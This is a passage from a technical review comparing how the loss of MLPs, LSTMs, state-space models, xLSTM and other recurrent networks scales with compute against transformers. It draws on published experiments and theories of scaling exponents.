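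The full pretraining run of Bachmann and colleagues' largest MLP took about 3.6 × 10^18 operations, by the formula they use. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) lists the accuracy and operations per image of many networks trained on ImageNet alone, which allows a rough comparison. DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, reached 72.2 per cent at 1.3 billion operations per image, and 300 training passes over ImageNet would take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations by the same formula. EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, reached 77.1 per cent at 0.39 billion operations per image, so even a thousand passes would take no more than that total.

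The MLP used more than twice the compute of either and ended 29 points below the transformer, or 21 with the averaging over crops. Its low-resolution images must account for some of the deficit. Bachmann and colleagues did not train CNNs or transformers under the same protocol, so there are no comparable exponents for those architectures. They asked whether MLPs might overtake other architectures at sufficient scale, but accept that their experiments were too small to tell.

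### Why Mixers and gMLPs are not evidence for plain MLPs

Networks with "MLP" in their names have done far better. In Tolstikhin and colleagues' experiments, the large MLP-Mixer trailed a ViT of similar design by 4.4 points on ImageNet after pretraining on 1.3 million images, by 1.6 after 14 million and by 0.8 after 300 million. In the last case, though, the Mixer took less processor time, 450 core-days against the ViT's 650.

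But the Mixer needs far fewer weights than a plain MLP would. The Base version represents an image as 196 patches with 768 features each, or 150,528 values. Because it shares weights, each layer needs only about 150,000 weights to mix the patches and 4.7 million to mix the features. A dense layer with 150,528 inputs and as many outputs would need 23 billion, over 4,000 times as many. Sharing weights across patches also builds in a CNN's assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

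Tolstikhin and colleagues tested the assumptions built into the Mixer by retraining it on scrambled images. Reordering the patches and scrambling the pixels inside every patch in one fixed way did not change its accuracy. One fixed shuffle of all the pixels across the whole image, which would not affect a plain MLP's accuracy, lowered the Mixer's by about 45 per cent and a ResNet's by about 75 per cent.

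The gMLP of Liu, Dai and colleagues also works on patches or tokens. In place of attention it has a gate, which splits the features at each position into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and mixes the second half across positions:

s(Z) = Z₁ ⊙ (W·Z₂ + b)

For *n* positions, *W* is an *n*-by-*n* matrix shared by all features and fixed for every input. On ImageNet, a gMLP with 73 million parameters reached 81.6 per cent accuracy, while a transformer reached 81.8 per cent with about a tenth more compute per image. The trained matrices contained local filters that repeated from position to position, so the gMLP had learned a form of convolution. Such matrices need little compute when there are few positions, which is why *VeloxNet* (2026) uses the gate in small image classifiers.

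On text, Liu, Dai and colleagues trained gMLPs to fill in masked words, as in BERT, a transformer from 2018. *W* became a convolution here too, and restricting it to that form did not reduce quality. This gMLP is therefore closer to Hyena, which also uses gates and long filters, than to a fully connected network.

The gMLP's perplexity improved with size at least as fast as the transformer's. It fell from 5.25 to 3.43 as the model grew from 59 to 357 million parameters, while the perplexity of transformers of about the same sizes fell from 4.91 to 3.47. The models were matched by parameter count, but gMLPs use more compute. In the full-scale tests, the large gMLP needed 26 per cent more than its transformer counterpart. On MultiNLI, the test with pairs of sentences, the gMLP scored below the transformer at every size, though the gap shrank from 3.8 points to 1.7. Adding one small attention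 head to each block closed the gap. A single attention layer had nearly done the same for Tay and colleagues' convolutions.

### The cost of a dense layer on text

Without weight sharing, a fully connected language model soon becomes impossibly large. Take 1,024 tokens with 768 numbers each, or 786,432 values. One dense layer that links every value to every output of the same shape needs

(1,024 × 768)² ≈ 6.2 × 10^11 weights.

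A transformer layer of that width has about 7 million weights, with 2.4 million in the four attention matrices and 4.7 million in the feed-forward network. The dense layer has about 87,000 times as many. If the text doubles in length, the number of weights quadruples in the dense layer and stays the same in the transformer layer.

The difference in computation is much smaller. The transformer applies its 7 million weights at all 1,024 positions and uses another 1.6 billion multiplications to compare positions and average values, for a total of about 9 billion. The dense layer needs about 70 times as many. A large company could pay for that in a small model, but the layer would also have to learn the link between "dogs" and "are" separately for each of about 500,000 pairs of positions.

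Most of a transformer's parameters are nevertheless in dense layers. The feed-forward network holds two thirds of the weights in the layer described above, and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are also dense. Fully connected layers evidently scale very well for processing the information at one position, but badly for moving information between positions.

### Language models with a fixed window

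The first neural language model, which Bengio and colleagues published in 2003, avoided the cost by looking at only a few recent words. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, rebuilt it and then enlarged it. The model joins the vectors of the last *k* words into one long vector and passes it through a dense layer, whose output serves to predict the next word:

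z = tanh(W · [x_(t−k); … ; x_(t−1)])

*W* has separate weights for each position in the window, but the model uses the same *W* as it slides the window along the text, so it amounts to a CNN with one wide filter layer.

Sun and Iyyer trained several versions on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 | 216.0 |
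| 2003 design with wider layers | 221 | 128.2 |
| 16 layers, modern training | 146 | 41.9 |
| The same, with a summary of earlier text | 148 | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 | 25.0 |

Size alone helped much less than depth combined with newer methods. The 16-layer model's perplexity rose to 660 without skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and to 418.5 with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimizer. The model in the third row closes about three quarters of the gap in loss between the 2003 design and the transformer. The model in the fourth row is not strictly fully connected, because its summary comes from a convolution over the words before the window.

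With fewer than 20 words of context, the window model beat a transformer of the same size. The window model's perplexity fell from 87 with three words to about 40 with 50 words, then levelled off, while the transformer kept improving. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs had also levelled off, at around 100 tokens.

The difference is clearest on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word readers can guess only from the wider context. The window model, even with its summary of earlier text, got 0.4 per cent of these words right, while the transformer got 30.6 per cent. On ordinary passages from the same source, the window model scored 30.5 per cent and the transformer 35.8 per cent.

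A wider window would require many more weights. Sun and Iyyer's main model used a window of 15 words, for which its first layer needs about 12 million weights, and a window of 1,024 words would need 840 million. They compared the architectures at a single size, so their results can't show how the scaling exponents differ, but they do show that the model's weakness is in using distant text.

### Structured matrices in place of dense ones

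If dense layers hold most of the weights, a more efficient substitute could improve both MLPs and transformers. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024), in *Compute Better Spent*, looked for one that assumes nothing about images or text. A dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs needs about a million weights. The alternative arranges the inputs in a 32 by 32 square, mixes the values within each row using a separate small matrix for each row, and then does the same for the columns. Every input can still affect every output, but the layer has only 65,536 weights. With as many weights as the dense layer, it could be about 6,500 units wide.

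This is the simplest member of a family that Qiu and colleagues call Block Tensor-Train (BTT). They trained MLPs and small vision transformers on CIFAR with several kinds of matrix and fitted the training error against compute. BTT had the largest scaling exponent in both architectures. Monarch matrices with four blocks lowered the error at a given compute but didn't change the exponent. Matrices that reuse the same weights within a layer had smaller exponents than dense ones.

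The finding conflicts with Hestness and colleagues' view that better designs shift the curve without changing its slope. But the exponents describe error on the training images, because test error did not follow a clean power law, and every model trained for a fixed number of steps rather than the optimal number for its size. The result also depended on tuning, since BTT's advantage disappeared with the dense layer's settings. At a width of 1,024, the study's rule sets the learning rate for BTT about 16 times higher than for a dense layer.

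Results in larger tests were mixed. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with BTT layers matched a dense one with up to 3.8 times less compute. On web text, small GPT-2 models with BTT also outperformed dense ones at the same total compute, but the gain came mainly from the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. When Qiu and colleagues excluded that layer's compute, BTT and dense models performed about equally, so on text BTT changed neither the exponent nor the coefficient of the scaling law for the rest of the network. The output layer's share of compute shrinks as models grow, so Qiu and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink too. A successor paper, *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), applies structured matrices to attention instead of dense layers.

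## Theory and diagnostic tests: why exponents might agree or differ

Experiments conflict on whether architecture changes a scaling exponent. Hestness and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in several recurrent networks, while Gundlach and colleagues measured a smaller one for LSTMs than for transformers. Theorists have tried to derive the exponent from more basic properties of the data, the network or the training process. If the data alone determined the exponent, a better architecture could only lower the curve by a constant factor. The LSTM's smaller exponent would then have to come from poor training, or from models too small for the theory to apply.

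### Exponents from the shape of the data

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021; journal version 2024), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues derive the exponent from geometry. An image of eight by eight pixels has 64 brightness values, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and line thickness. Images of digits therefore lie on something like a curved surface, or manifold, within the 64-dimensional space. The number of independent directions on the manifold is its intrinsic dimension, *d*.

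Suppose that a network fits all *D* training examples exactly, and that both its answers and the correct ones change smoothly across the manifold. Its error on a new example then depends on the distance to the nearest training example. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in *d* dimensions, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network connects the examples with a good piecewise linear approximation, its error grows as the square of the distance, and a squared-error loss grows as the fourth power:

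L(D) ∝ D^(−4/d)

The same reasoning applies to parameters when data are unlimited. A network with *P* parameters can divide the manifold into roughly *P* regions, and the loss falls as P^(−4/d). With eight intrinsic dimensions the exponent is 0.5, so four times the data halves the loss. With 40 dimensions it is 0.1, and halving the loss takes about a thousand times the data. Architecture affects only the coefficient, by determining how sharply the network's outputs can change between neighbouring points.

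Bahri and colleagues tested the formula by training fully connected networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with inputs of two to nine dimensions. The exponents closely matched 4/d. For CNNs trained on real images, they describe the relationship as "less clear". Adding noise to the images changed the exponent a lot, but merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones did not. Both results fit the idea that the exponent depends on the input data.

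They also varied the width and depth of ResNets. Making the layers up to 12 times wider raised the exponent until it levelled off at a certain width, while going from 10 to 40 layers had little effect. The exponent may therefore be independent of the network's proportions only once the network is wide enough. These networks were all CNNs, so the test does not compare different families of architecture.

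D'Amico and colleagues compared architecture families on the same images. The table gives the exponents they measured for how test error changes with the number of training images. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Architecture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| ResNet | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

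The data clearly matter, since all three architectures have their largest exponent on MNIST and their smallest on CIFAR-100. But the ResNet's exponent on CIFAR-10 is more than twice that of either other network. The simple CNN is closer to the transformer than to the ResNet, so the difference is not simply between convolution and attention. Each architecture was tested at only one size, and experiments with wider ResNets showed that size can affect the exponent. The results still contradict the strong claim that the data alone determine the exponent in networks of ordinary size.

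Results on language are another difficulty for the manifold theory, which predicts that the exponents for parameters and data should move together. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text and on progressively simpler imitations of it, ending with text in which each token depends only on the one before. As the text became simpler, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

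### Fixed exponents within the transformer family

A different theory attributes the exponents to how language models work rather than to the geometry of their data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all share the same exponents and differ only in their coefficients. Their position paper combines three mechanisms:

- **Training time.** As a model's predicted probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, the softmax function weakens the training signal, and the loss falls with an exponent of one third.
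- **Width.** A model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the width *m*.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers *ℓ*.

In ordinary pretraining each step uses new text, so the amount of data *D* can stand in for training time:

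L = E + a/D^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12·m²·ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width, so the last two terms fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter count. With an exponent of one third for both data and parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a compute exponent of one sixth. Halving the removable loss would then take 64 times the compute, far less than the 1,700 times implied by Gundlach and colleagues' fit for modern transformers.

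Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three families of transformers, including Chinchilla and Pythia, a set of public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary for four of the Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes and the two smallest did not follow the pattern. Barkeshli and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.5, which doesn't match the theory either, though their transformers had only two layers.

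The claim covers transformers and variants that keep the same mechanisms, such as the Switch Transformer. Liu and Gore tested no LSTMs or CNNs. An LSTM language model also ends in a softmax, so the training-time mechanism could well apply to it. The depth mechanism is less likely to apply. If it did, the term *c/ℓ* would stay fixed in a single-layer LSTM, and the loss would level off above *E* however wide the network became. Gundlach and colleagues saw no such floor in their single-layer LSTMs, although the models may have been too small to show one.

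The theory also applies only once a model's predictions are sharply peaked. Liu and Gore say that exponents depend on the data earlier in training. Gundlach and colleagues' models typically gave the right token a probability of around 1 per cent, so they were probably still in this early phase. The different exponents they found for LSTMs and transformers therefore don't contradict the theory, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same difference in much larger models.

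### Force fields: a change of exponent outside language

The strongest evidence that architecture can change an exponent comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atomic positions. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. Equivariant architectures guarantee this behaviour, while an unconstrained network has to learn it from examples.

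The four architectures in the experiment all pass messages between atoms. Ordinary transformers became unstable as they grew. Each network trained once on up to 34 million molecules. The last column of the table follows from the compute exponent.

| Architecture | Geometric information it processes | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Compute exponent | Loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
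| Unconstrained | raw relative positions | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed directional patterns | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 60% |

The fitted curves of GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at about 10^16 FLOP, and GemNet-OC has the lower loss below that point. Because equivariant networks use GPUs less efficiently, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also plotted loss against hours of training. The architectures with more built-in symmetry again had steeper slopes.

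A smaller intrinsic dimension does not easily explain the result. Rotational symmetry removes only three dimensions, and the molecules here averaged 27 atoms, or about 81 coordinates. If the exponent is inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension, removing three dimensions would raise it from 0.31 to 0.75 only if the molecules started with about five. The three equivariant networks also differ widely from one another, although all respect the same symmetry.

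Teaching the symmetry through examples, rather than building it into the network, left the compute exponent unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network on each molecule plus five randomly rotated copies, which took six times the compute per molecule. By contrast, Brehmer and colleagues, whose work the study cites, found that unconstrained networks trained with such copies could match equivariant ones if they had enough compute.

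The networks were small enough to fit on one GPU. The eSEN settings came from earlier work, while the other three architectures got their own tuning search. The compute fits also assume an irreducible loss of zero, which probably matters little here because a separate fit estimated it to be near zero for all four architectures. In general, Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

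Within each architecture, the data and parameter exponents are almost equal, as the manifold theory predicts. The theory could also be consistent with the differences between architectures, because Bahri and colleagues define the manifold by how a trained network represents the data, and a better architecture might produce a representation with fewer dimensions. But the theory would then be much less useful for choosing an architecture, because one would have to train each network to find its *d*.

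The experiment shows that architecture can change an exponent. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in language, because rotational symmetry is an exact law of physics and nobody has found an equally exact law of text to build into a network.

### The LSTM's fixed-size memory

Three features of the LSTM could explain its weakness on text: its fixed-size memory, the many steps its training signal must pass through, and its need to compute those steps in order. Researchers have tested the effects of memory most directly, using tasks in which networks must copy their input.

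Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit that applies to LSTMs, Mamba and every other network with a fixed-size memory. A memory of *b* bits has 2^b possible states. There are V^L possible strings of *L* letters from an alphabet of *V* letters, and two strings that leave the memory in the same state must produce the same copy. For random strings, therefore:

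probability of a correct copy ≤ 2^b / V^L

The memory has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, so adding weights helps only if it also enlarges the memory. A two-layer transformer can avoid this problem. At each step it looks in the original for the last few letters it has written, then writes the letter that follows them. This works unless that sequence occurs more than once in the original. To copy longer strings, the transformer only needs to look for longer sequences, and its width grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

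Strings of moderate length fall well below this limit. A string of 300 random letters holds about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 32-bit numbers. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also tested whether networks learn to use the memory they have. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters and an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train.

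The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the LSTM did not learn to copy them. When trained on strings of up to 50 letters, all the networks eventually learned to copy strings of that length. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than that. The transformers declined more gradually, and one with a specially designed position encoding remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

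A lookup test isolates the role of memory more clearly. The network receives a text and a short sequence from it, and has to produce the letters that follow that sequence in the text. When the sequence came after the text, the LSTM and Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training. When it came first, they succeeded at every length tested and outperformed some of the transformers, because they could look for the sequence while processing the text and ignore the rest.

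The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions were about equally good at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs got longer.

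Yet the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size. A fixed-size memory clearly impairs recall, but a network with one does not necessarily have a higher average loss. Fixed-size memory is therefore unlikely to fully explain the large gap between LSTMs and transformers that Gundlach and colleagues measured on passages of only 128 tokens.

Memory can still affect the loss per FLOP. An LSTM layer of width *w* carries 2*w* numbers from one step to the next and needs about 8*w*² weights to update them, so doubling the memory takes about four times the weights and computation per token. A transformer can store more keys and values without any new weights, though it then has to make more comparisons. If larger models benefit more from distant text, as Kaplan and colleagues found for transformers, an LSTM would have to devote a growing share of its compute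 to memory to keep up. That could reduce its exponent as well as raise its coefficient.

A small memory is enough for some tasks. Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a network had to track a single value that changed occasionally. LSTMs easily handled sequences unlike those in training, but transformers failed on them.

### Long gradient paths

An LSTM may also fail to learn to store information that its memory could hold. To connect an error at token 101 with something at token 1, training must send a signal back through 100 steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, about 0.003 per cent of the signal remains, and if it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analyse both problems in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. To control exploding signals they propose clipping,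 which scales down any signal above a set size, and to counter vanishing signals they propose a mild constraint during training.

The LSTM was designed to remedy vanishing signals. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the LSTM's memory cell connects to itself with a fixed weight of one. The forget gate replaces this fixed weight with a learned value. At an average gate value of 0.99, 37 per cent of the signal remains after 100 steps, compared with only 0.6 per cent at 0.95.

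The copying experiments offer some support for this explanation. The LSTM learned to copy only shorter strings even though its memory had ample room for 300 letters, which suggests a problem with learning rather than capacity. Mamba also has a fixed-size memory but did learn the longer strings. However, Mamba had four times as many parameters as the LSTM, and an LSTM could have trouble storing letters in its memory even with a perfect training signal. Separating the explanations would require varying the memory size and the length of the gradient path independently.

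Updates that barely improve the network raise the loss reached with a given number of FLOPs, because they take as much computation as useful ones. This happens whether training uses the full gradient path or cuts it off at 32 tokens, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

### Idle hardware

Computing the steps in order has a different effect. A network that finishes the same calculations more slowly ends up with the same weights and the same loss. If a chip can perform *F* operations per hour and the network keeps it busy for a fraction *u* of the time, then *H* hours of training supply *u·F·H* FLOP. The scaling law against hours is:

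L(H) = E + A·(u·F)^(−α) · H^(−α)

The fraction *u* changes the coefficient but not the exponent, provided that it stays the same at every scale. If a transformer keeps its chips busy 40 per cent of the time and an LSTM 4 per cent, the LSTM needs ten times as many hours for the same number of FLOP, whether the run is small or large.

If *u* changes with scale, the slope against hours can also change. Wider layers and larger batches give an LSTM more work to do in parallel at each step, so its disadvantage could shrink as the model grows. Longer passages, however, only add steps that must run in order.

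Gundlach and colleagues measured compute in FLOP, so idle hardware cannot directly explain the LSTM's smaller exponent in their experiment. It may have contributed indirectly, because slow training makes large experiments expensive and leaves researchers with less experience tuning LSTMs. Recurrent networks redesigned to train in parallel can avoid much of this slowdown, but any gain in loss per FLOP must come from other design changes.

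### What the derivations take for granted

The manifold argument assumes that the network gives the right answer for every training example. Whether an LSTM can do this on long texts is in dispute. The copying proof shows that a network with a fixed-size memory cannot do it once the strings are long enough. Having enough memory does not guarantee success either, since the LSTM that failed on 300 letters had enough.

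Other derivations make similar assumptions. The perceptron that D'Amico and colleagues analyse learns from examples labelled by another perceptron, so it can always represent the correct rule. Liu and Gore start from mechanisms they identified in transformers. Smoothness is also a questionable assumption for text. Changing only "dogs" to "dog" in "The dogs in the old garden" changes the correct verb from "are" to "is".

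The manifold theory therefore predicts that an LSTM should have the same exponent as a transformer, provided that it can represent and learn everything the data require. An LSTM may come close to meeting this condition on short passages, which would fit the equal data exponents that Bansal and colleagues found in translation with an LSTM decoder. The copying results give reason to doubt that it meets the condition on long passages, but they measure exact recall, and theory does not show how much of the average loss on ordinary text depends on exact recall.

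## Redesigned recurrent networks and hybrids

Researchers have blamed the LSTM's weakness on text on its fixed-size memory, its long gradient paths and its need to compute steps in order. Engineers can test these explanations by changing any of the three features and measuring how the redesigned network scales. If a recurrent network without one of these features scales like a transformer, then recurrence in general was not holding the LSTM back, though that feature may have been.

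### Four ways to change the recurrence

An LSTM has to work through a text in order because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, removed that dependence. In their quasi-LSTM the gates depend only on the layer's current input, which leaves one operation that links each step to the next:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + u_t

Here *u* is the new content after gating. The network can compute every *f* and *u* in advance, and two steps combine into a single step of the same form:

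c_2 = (f_2 ⊙ f_1) ⊙ c_0 + (f_2 ⊙ u_1 + u_2)

A program can therefore merge steps one and two at the same time as steps three and four, and so on, and then merge the results in pairs. This procedure, a parallel scan, covers 1,024 words in ten rounds. Stanić's group used a simpler version that handles 8 or 16 words at once. On one type of graphics card, a small quasi-LSTM processed 11,143 tokens per second in training, compared with 1,462 for an ordinary LSTM of the same width and 55,416 for a transformer of similar size.

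Mamba, the best-known state-space model, also has a linear memory update. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gives it as h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t. The matrix A_t is diagonal, so each entry of the memory fades at its own rate and doesn't mix with the others.

xLSTM also enlarges the memory. Its mLSTM layers store a matrix *C* in each attention-like head, where an LSTM stores a vector. At each step the layer fades the old matrix and adds the product of a value vector and a key vector:

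C_t = f_t·C_(t−1) + i_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

A query vector later reads the matrix. If keys have 128 numbers and values have 256, each head stores 32,768 numbers. Doubling both lengths quadruples the memory but only doubles the number of weights that produce the keys and values, so adding memory requires far fewer additional weights than in an LSTM.

Danieli and colleagues at Apple kept the update nonlinear and parallelized training in another way. They treat the memory states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations and start by guessing them all. They then replace the nonlinear update with a linear approximation near that guess, solve the resulting system with a parallel scan, and use the solution as the next guess. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a step-by-step calculation.

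The scan has to multiply matrices as wide as the memory, which would require far too much computation if those matrices were full. Danieli and colleagues therefore made the LSTM's recurrent matrices diagonal. In the resulting ParaLSTM, the gates for each memory entry depend on that entry's past but not on the other entries, and fully connected layers mix the entries afterwards.

| Design | Memory in each layer | Do the gates depend on the previous state? | Parallel training along the text |
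|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | two vectors | yes, on every entry | no |
| Quasi-LSTM | one vector | no | in blocks |
| Mamba | a short vector for each feature | no | yes |
| xLSTM (mLSTM layers) | a matrix for each head | no | yes |
| ParaLSTM | two vectors | yes, each entry on its own past | yes |

### An extrapolated crossover at 50,000 hours

Stanić and colleagues compared the quasi-LSTM with a GPT-style transformer on 85 gigabytes of books. They measured compute in hours on a reference graphics card, so time when the hardware sits idle counts as compute used. For each budget they searched for the best model size and batch size. The table gives the perplexity per byte of text.

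| Hours | Transformer | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.262 | 2.518 |
| 12 | 2.197 | 2.463 |
| 24 | 2.146 | 2.361 |
| 48 | 2.087 | 2.280 |
| 96 | 2.032 | 2.215 |

The transformer did better than the quasi-LSTM at every budget tested, but the quasi-LSTM's fitted line was steeper. If extended, the two lines would meet at roughly 50,000 hours, about 500 times the largest budget in the experiment.

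The crossover also depends on the choice of axes. The published slopes and intercepts treat perplexity as a straight line against the logarithm of hours. That line cannot hold indefinitely, because after about 5 million hours it would put the quasi-LSTM's perplexity below 1, which is impossible. It also favours the network that starts with higher perplexity, because the same proportional improvement is a larger absolute drop. Measured as loss, the quasi-LSTM improved by 13.9 per cent between 6 and 96 hours and the transformer by 13.1 per cent. These figures correspond to power-law exponents of 0.054 and 0.051, which are too close to predict a crossover at any realistic scale.

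Plotted against FLOP, the quasi-LSTM's scaling curve does look steeper than the transformer's, with an exponent of 0.065 compared with 0.052, calculated in the same way. But the best quasi-LSTM reached a perplexity of 2.215 with 2.4 exaFLOP (2.4 × 10^18 FLOP), while a transformer reached a better (lower) perplexity of 2.197 with 1.5 exaFLOP. These results, which Stanić and colleagues report themselves, contradict their claim that the quasi-LSTM beats the transformer after roughly 2 exaFLOP.

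The group did not train the ordinary LSTM to completion, because it was too slow. At its measured speed, it would have processed about 500 million tokens in 96 hours, compared with 3.85 billion for the quasi-LSTM. The experiment therefore can't show how much the simpler gates increase the loss.

### Linear models up to 7 billion parameters

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, compared three linear designs with LLaMA, a standard transformer, at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Members of the group had designed all three linear models. Each has a fixed-size memory with a linear update, but they differ in how that memory decays. In TNL it decays at a fixed rate, in HGRN2 the rate depends on the input, and in cosFormer2 it does not decay. Every model was trained on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese text, with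 a context of 8,192 tokens.

The fitted exponents were 0.075 to 0.077 for the linear models and 0.080 for LLaMA, so LLaMA's loss fell slightly faster as compute increased, but the linear models started from a lower loss. At the compute budget for which the best LLaMA model has about 180 million parameters, HGRN2's loss was 6 per cent lower than LLaMA's. With exponents this close, compute for both models would have to increase tenfold about six times before LLaMA's loss matched HGRN2's.

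Much of the linear models' lead comes from the compute that attention requires. By Shen and colleagues' count, comparing *n* positions in a transformer of width *d* adds a fraction n/(6d) to the compute of the rest of the network. At 8,192 tokens, this adds 267 per cent for their narrowest model (width 512) but only 33 per cent for their widest (width 4,096). A linear model avoids nearly all of this overhead. Because the overhead shrinks as the transformer gets wider, it also makes the transformer's curve steeper. The small difference in exponents may therefore have nothing to do with how well the architectures learn.

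The fits are rough. Compute in a linear model is almost proportional to parameters times tokens, so the exponents for the best model size and the best number of tokens should add up to about 1. In the published fits they add up to between 1.09 and 1.12. All the models also used the same fixed learning rate, although larger models usually need a lower one.

In the largest study of this kind, *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Each run used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest used almost a million times as much compute as the largest LSTM run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. At every compute level in that range, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

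xLSTM's advantage over the transformer is in the coefficient of the power law. At 22 tokens per parameter, Beck and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The transformer's exponent was also slightly larger at the four higher ratios they compared, up to 550. Their statement that xLSTM "outscales" transformers is therefore true only in the sense that its curve is lower.

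In the same study, the best xLSTM for a given compute budget had more parameters than the best transformer but trained on about as many tokens. When loss was plotted against model size for these models, both architectures fell close to one line. An xLSTM thus seems to learn about as much per parameter as a transformer, and its curve is lower because the compute it saves on attention goes into a larger model.

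The saving grows with context length. Beck and colleagues repeated part of the study with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. The best transformer for a given budget became much smaller as the context grew, and it trained on fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. By Shen's formula, attention adds 17 per cent to the compute of a transformer 2,048 units wide at a context of 2,048 tokens, 67 per cent at 8,192 and 133 per cent at 16,384. (Some counts halve these figures, because a word attends only to earlier words.)

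The comparison may favour xLSTM for two reasons. Both architectures were trained with a recipe developed for xLSTM, the reverse of the bias in Tay and colleagues' experiments. The transformers also used full attention in every layer, whereas many recent ones limit most layers to a window of nearby words. Three of the five authors, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM.

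### RWKV at short context

An experiment with a context of only 1,024 tokens had the opposite result. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) mainly studied networks whose units send binary pulses, but as baselines they also trained non-spiking versions of a transformer and of RWKV, a recurrent language model with a linear update. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture.

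| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer loss | RWKV loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 0.168 |
| 1 × 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 0.166 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 0.151 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 0.164 |

At the three larger budgets, RWKV needed 3.0, 3.4 and 2.6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss, according to interpolation between the transformer's results. This multiple shows no trend, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply that the plain LSTM's multiple nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The compute count leaves out the attention calculation, which would add 11 to 44 per cent to the transformer's total at the widths in the study, too little to explain a factor of three.

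Saunders and colleagues trained each baseline configuration once and covered a narrow range of compute, but their result still makes it unlikely that every redesigned recurrent network beats the transformer at equal compute. They used a 2023 version of RWKV whose memory grows only in proportion to its width, and it may have done worse because it lacks the matrix memory in xLSTM.

The next table lists the slopes. The exponents describe the total loss, including any irreducible part, and can only be compared within a row. The figures in the first three rows are calculated from published losses or fits, and those for the plain LSTM cover the step from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP.

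| Recurrent network | Context (tokens) | Its exponent | Transformer's exponent | Lower loss at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM (2025 experiment) | 128 | 0.042 | 0.053 | transformer |
| Quasi-LSTM | 512 | 0.065 | 0.052 | transformer |
| RWKV | 1,024 | 0.049 | 0.051 | transformer |
| HGRN2 | 8,192 | 0.075 | 0.080 | HGRN2 |
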